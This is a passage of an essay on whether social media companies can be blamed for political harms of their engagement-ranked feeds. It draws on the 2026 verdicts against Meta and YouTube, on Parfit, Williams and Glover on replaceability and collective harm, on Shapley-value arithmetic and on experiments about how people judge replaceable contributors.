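The first half of the dilemma helps founders. The second half helps large companies less than it seems to, because even if they argue that it is now too late, some parts of a platform, such as the weights in its ranking formula, are much easier to change than others. Facebook set the angry emoji's weight to zero without losing activity, and it introduced 63 emergency measures around the 2020 election. X has changed its weights repeatedly.

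A company can quickly change a number in its feed's ranking formula, but the effects of the old number may last because people and businesses have already adapted to it. Users of X who switched off the ranked feed kept following the activists they had found through it. Publishers have hired staff to write for the feed, and the company has promised investors the revenue it brings in.

Because forecasts are so poor, Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that are easy to correct and to keep checking for mistakes. On this view, if the founders made a mistake, it was failing to check how the feed affected people. Facebook constantly tested what kept people on the site, and it could have used the same tests to measure whether they came away angrier or better informed. Haugen's documents show that it did some research of this kind later, but mostly after the feed had hundreds of millions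 of users.

### What juries decided in 2026

In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico considered what the companies knew about the dangers of their products. Both cases concerned harm to children and teenagers, not public discourse, but they are relevant here because a jury had to decide, among other things, whether harm was foreseeable.

A 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found both Meta and YouTube negligent. Jurors answered yes on Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube when asked whether the company knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way. MLex reports the same finding against Meta. Since either condition was enough for a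 yes, the answer doesn't prove that anyone at YouTube realized the danger. The law usually judges a claim of ignorance by what a careful company would have found out.

The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. The Daily Journal reports that jurors split 10 to 2 on negligent design and foreseeability. They awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment.

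The New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). It set a penalty of $375 million for 75,000 violations of consumer law. A judge then heard further evidence, and New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites several internal documents about design. A May 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time spent. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. An expert witness testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like designs".

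Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, after the trial judge had refused a new trial, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta also plans to appeal in New Mexico, and maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex for any single app to explain. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* also disputes the reasoning in these cases. It argues that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects, and that the science does not support calling most young people's use an addiction.

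A second New Mexico case dealt more directly with public discourse. In September, a jury found that Facebook had wilfully misled users 43.9 million times, with statements about misinformation and hate speech as well as privacy (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). But the jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about Covid-19 (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, Associated Press). In October, the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He found that the company had continued to make promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

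That finding is directly relevant to what Facebook knew, but it concerns whether the company told the truth, not whether its feed made politics worse. Meta argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. The state's attorney general expects an appeal, which he thinks could take three or four years.

The harm to discourse would be harder to prove in court than the harm to K.G.M., partly because it depends on other people's choices. In a federal case brought by school districts, also about minors, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let most of the negligence claims go ahead but excluded harms that depended on third-party acts the companies could not have foreseen. A teenager who can't stop scrolling is responding to the design itself, whereas a man who reads angry posts and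 then attacks a refugee shelter has made a decision of his own. A company can be held responsible for such an attack only if it had reason to expect that kind of decision, as Facebook did in Myanmar after the riots of 2014.

### How the excuse weakens over time

The argument that the effects were unpredictable is strong for Facebook's launch in 2004. The site had no feed, the available warnings were about something else, and well-informed people still expected social media to be good for democracy until at least 2011. The argument is weaker for the introduction of engagement ranking. Nobody outside the companies had measured its effect on political posts, but by then the companies were big enough to do so and had the tools.

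The excuse that a company could not have foreseen the harm gets much weaker once the company has received specific warnings. Facebook had lost this excuse in Myanmar by 2015 at the latest, and for its new ranking formula by about 2019. Much less has come out about what TikTok, YouTube and Twitter knew of their effects on politics, but that may only be because nobody there leaked internal documents.

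Parker had left long before the company learned most of this, so the excuse still applies fairly well to him. Zuckerberg was in charge throughout, and by 2019 he was in a quite different position from when he started the company in a Harvard dormitory.

Once a company knows about a harm, it is to blame only for what it could then have changed. Facebook's staff linked the angry emoji to toxic posts in 2019, and the company stopped counting it when ranking posts in September 2020. On that evidence, Facebook is to blame for about a year of avoidable anger from a single setting, a far smaller charge than having polarized America but one that is much harder to rebut.

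## Whether a likely replacement reduces a company's responsibility

A company that knew about a harm and could have prevented it can still say that a rival would have done the same thing. Facebook could say this about engagement ranking, which Twitter and VK had adopted by 2016. This excuse conflates three questions: whether the company made a difference, whether it caused harm, and whether it is to blame.

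Making a difference, causing harm and being to blame are separate things. Suppose a man poisons a village well an hour before his neighbour was going to. He made almost no difference to how long the villagers lived, but he caused their deaths, and most people would blame him. A host who unknowingly serves peanuts to an allergic guest makes a difference and causes harm, but does nothing wrong.

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

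The counterfactual comparative account of harm is an attempt to define harm by the difference an event makes. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) states that, on this account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. This is the net effect formula applied to a single person. The account explains, for example, how an early death can harm someone who feels nothing, since she would otherwise have had more good years.

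The account gives implausible results in cases of preemption, where one agent causes a harm that another stood ready to cause. By this definition, the man who poisoned the well barely harmed the villagers, because they would have died that day anyway. Likewise, a company whose feed makes a town more hostile has harmed nobody if a competitor was about to launch an identical feed there.

A company can't always use the definition this way, because the definition applies to one person at a time. Suppose a rival's feed would have led to just as many attacks on refugees, but in different towns. The total would be the same, but the refugees who were actually attacked would have been safe without the company, so the company harmed them.

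*The preemption problem* argues that none of the attempts it examines to repair the account works. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) reports a broader objection by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student. He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor true that he wouldn't have been. That seems quite plausible for a world without Facebook, where small accidents in 2004 might have decided which network won. Averaging over the possible replacements may still help someone make a decision, but it wouldn't show that any particular person would have been better off.

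### Harms that several agents cause together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted that a single act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He imagined X and Y shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither X nor Y harmed him, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. X and Y together harmed him, because he would have lived if neither had fired.

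Parfit excludes bystanders by counting only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In his example, X and Y kill him. He would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of his killers.

If Meta, TikTok or YouTube shut down its short-video feed, many of its users would watch the others, so each company can say that its own feed makes little difference. But if people would be better off had all three built gentler feeds, the companies are arguably harming them together.

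Parfit's argument about the two shooters fits an unbuilt rival less well. Both shooters fired, whereas a company that would have replaced Facebook but never got the chance did nothing. The set of harmful acts would then contain only Facebook's, which made no difference because the rival would have caused the same harm. One could add the rival's readiness to the set, but then the rival would share responsibility for a harm it did nothing to cause.

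Carlson and colleagues raise other problems. In one of their cases, a man with a headache takes two painkillers, which cure it but give him heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured the headache without the heartburn. Each pill left him worse off given that he took the other, so each harmed him, though the two together left him better off than taking none. The best-known theory of joint harm, by Neil Feit, implies that the two pills together both harmed and benefited him overall, which Carlson and colleagues regard as impossible. They also find it more natural to say that each of Parfit's shooters harmed their victim, which Parfit has to deny.

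Other philosophers define harm through causation. In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott proposes that people suffer harm when something causes them to be worse off. This definition handles the poisoned well if "worse off" means worse off than with clean water, so it still needs a comparator. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a historical baseline, which compares people with how they were before. On that version, a company whose feed made people more hostile than they used to be would have harmed them, regardless of what would have replaced it. The drawback is that the company would count as harming them even if its feed was much milder than the one it kept out.

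None of these definitions is generally accepted, but we can decide who is to blame without agreeing on one. Even Parfit, who thinks neither shooter harmed him, thinks both acted wrongly.

### George the chemist

The best-known example of the excuse comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a new chemistry PhD, can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older chemist points out that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job would go to someone with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

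Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have a strong case for telling George to accept the job. His family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. People already reason this way about good deeds. The EA Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, quotes an example from Benjamin Todd about a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't become a surgeon, someone else would probably have done many of those operations, so her real impact is smaller than 100 lives. If being replaceable reduces her credit, it seems consistent that it should also reduce George's blame.

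Ignoring replacements can also lead to bad choices. Parfit imagines that he can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and knows that somebody else will save the life if he doesn't. He should save the arm, because then both people are saved.

Bernard Williams thinks George would be wrong to accept the job, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. A strict consequentialist would hold George just as responsible for the weapons research he fails to prevent as for the research he carries out. George might then have to give up a conviction he has built his life around because of other people's plans, and Williams calls this an attack on his integrity. But Williams doesn't apply this idea mechanically. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty prisoners by shooting one himself, and Williams thinks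 Jim probably should.

The argument from integrity applies to people who object to what they are asked to do. It could support an engineer who refuses to work on a feed she thinks is damaging politics, even if a colleague will take over the next morning. It is much weaker against a founder who likes his product, and a company doesn't have convictions in the way George does.

George's case is also a poor model for a market leader. The older chemist wanted George in the laboratory because he would work more slowly than his replacement. Other companies copied Facebook. To use George's excuse, Facebook would need evidence that its rivals would have been worse, and the existence of rivals doesn't show that.

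### Glover on making no difference

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. He begins by noting that this would also excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, because somebody will always be willing to do those jobs.

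Glover is nevertheless a consequentialist, and *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes from Pomona College, summarizes his position as the view that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He rejects the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because a full description of what the scientist does includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the results would be the same as if one of them did, so the question doesn't change the conclusion.

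He replies that the excuse usually leaves out side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for something more useful, and his replacement might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. Side effects can also build on themselves, as when each person who abandons a currency makes the next more likely to do so.

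Glover admits that the side effects of refusing won't always decide the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence by refusing. But a refusal by someone like Mark Zuckerberg would have had considerable side effects. If Facebook had publicly given up engagement ranking in 2016, other companies, advertisers and legislators would have noticed, and some rivals might have followed.

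Glover separately considers the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each takes one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but each had only a hundred, so they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a fraction of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a feed that makes each of a billion users imperceptibly colder towards the other party. It doesn't apply to all-or-nothing outcomes, such as an election that one side wins by a million votes, where an extra vote doesn't change who wins.

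He is unsympathetic to people who refuse only to avoid doing wrong themselves, since others may suffer as a result. But he also separates judging an act from judging a person, which limits the excuse. If a rival really would have launched the same feed, we learn something about the results of launching it but very little about the character of an executive who thought the feed was harmful and launched it for the money.

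### Two companies and ten units of harm

In a simple example, companies A and B run similar feeds in the same country. Either feed alone would cause 10 units of harm, and the two together also cause 10, perhaps because people have limited time to spend getting angry online.

The counterfactual impact of each company is the harm with both minus the harm if it left:

10 − 10 = 0

The two zeros don't add up to the 10 units of harm. The Shapley value is a way to divide the whole total among the companies. Each company's share is the harm it adds when the companies arrive one after another, averaged over every possible order of arrival.

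| Order of arrival | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 5 |

Zero is the right number for a company deciding alone whether to leave while the other stays. Suppose leaving would cost A the equivalent of 4 units of harm. If its managers used the Shapley value, they would expect to prevent 5 units and would leave, but the harm would stay at 10 and the 4 units would be wasted.

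If both companies left, they would prevent 10 units of harm at a cost of 8, so leaving together would be worthwhile. Parfit argues that doing the best one can alone isn't always enough, and that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better and whether they could persuade it to do so. A company that can't reduce the harm by leaving on its own might still have a duty to propose a joint agreement or support a law.

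The Shapley value is more useful for dividing compensation. If A and B have to compensate the people they harmed, charging each 5 units covers the whole cost and treats equal conduct equally. But it is a poor guide to action, as another of Parfit's examples shows. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five volunteers are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people on her own. If all five help the miners, dividing the credit equally, as the Shapley value also does, gives each volunteer 20 lives. That is more than the ten she could save on her own, but the other four can save the miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die unnecessarily.

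This way of dividing harm can also be a strange measure of blame. If ten companies ran the same feed and the total harm was still 10 units, each company's share would be 1, although A had behaved no better than before. If B had only been ready to enter the market, including it in the calculation would assign it 5 units even though it had done nothing. Counting only companies that acted would assign all 10 units to A, even though the harm would have been the same if A had left.

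### How people judge replaceable contributors

In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) tested whether people hold someone less responsible when others could have taken their place. They ran three experiments with 100 participants each. Half the participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had each done a necessary part of building a ship. The researchers varied how many other villagers could have stood in for each contributor, and these participants rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 100. The other half rated gears in a machine, some of which had spares.

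The researchers predicted that ratings would fall as the chance of finding a replacement rose:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that a particular stand-in would have been available. If two stand-ins each had a 50% chance of being available, replaceability would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%.

In the first experiment, contributors with more possible replacements got lower ratings, and the first replacement made the most difference. The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four replacements got an average rating of 63 when all four were probably free and about 70 when all four were probably busy. So participants considered whether a replacement would have been available, as well as how many there were. The pattern was the same in the third experiment, where participants also knew how likely the original contributor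 had been to help.

However, the ratings didn't fall very far. With four stand-ins who were probably free, a replacement was more than 99% certain on the figures that best fit participants' answers, so the original craftsperson made almost no difference to whether the village got its ship. The average rating was still 63, compared with the model's estimate of about 77 for someone with no replacement. Some participants also seem to have ignored replacements. In the first experiment, a model that counts only the actual contribution was the better fit for 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople. Most people seem to think that being replaceable reduces responsibility modestly but doesn't remove it.

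These results are only indirect evidence about blame, because the outcomes were always good: the ship was built and the machine worked. Participants also gave replaceable gears lower ratings. Since people don't praise or blame gears, participants may have been judging causal importance more than moral responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad outcomes. They cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for a fixed sum as part of a market trade than when deciding individually. If people are more willing to do harm when they think someone else will do it anyway, a society has a reason not to accept that excuse too easily.

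### A founder, an executive and a regulator

How much difference a founder in 2004 made depends on how likely each replacement for his network was, but his blame depends mainly on what he could have foreseen. If he had no reason to expect the harm, a likely replacement adds little to his defence. It also reduces the good he can take credit for, because another network that brought the same hostility would probably have helped people find old classmates and organize protests too.

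An executive choosing a ranking formula has a much weaker excuse, because no rival can set her company's weights. A harmful feed at TikTok matters to Facebook's choice only if a gentler formula would drive Facebook's users there. Suppose the new formula cuts the harm per user from 10 units to 7, and a tenth of users leave for a rival whose feed does 14. The average harm is then (0.9 × 7) + (0.1 × 14), or 7.7, which is still below 10. About 43% of users would have to leave before the change did more harm than good. When Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji, its users remained as active as before, so it seems unlikely that a change like that one would drive so many away.

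She might reply that if she refused to approve the old formula, her employer would find someone else to approve it. That is George's position, and it could justify staying if she used the job to get a better formula adopted, but not if she approved the old one. The excuse is more believable from the engineer who types in the number, since the company could replace him in an afternoon. Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people held those who made a decision more responsible than those who carried it out, and they suggest that this may be because those who carry out decisions are easier to replace.

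A regulator can change what all the companies do at once. In the example with A and B, a rule that binds only A prevents nothing, and a rule that binds both prevents all 10 units. So if every company says that its rivals would do the same, that is a good reason for the regulator to write a rule for the whole industry. The rule would achieve less if users could easily move to a service the regulator can't reach, as some Parler users did when they turned to other fringe sites.

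The regulator also has to decide what to charge companies for harm they have already done. Total compensation should equal the damage, and the Shapley value is a reasonable way to split it among the companies that took part. Punishments don't have to add up to a fixed total. If two people shoot and kill a man at the same moment, they can each receive a full sentence for murder.
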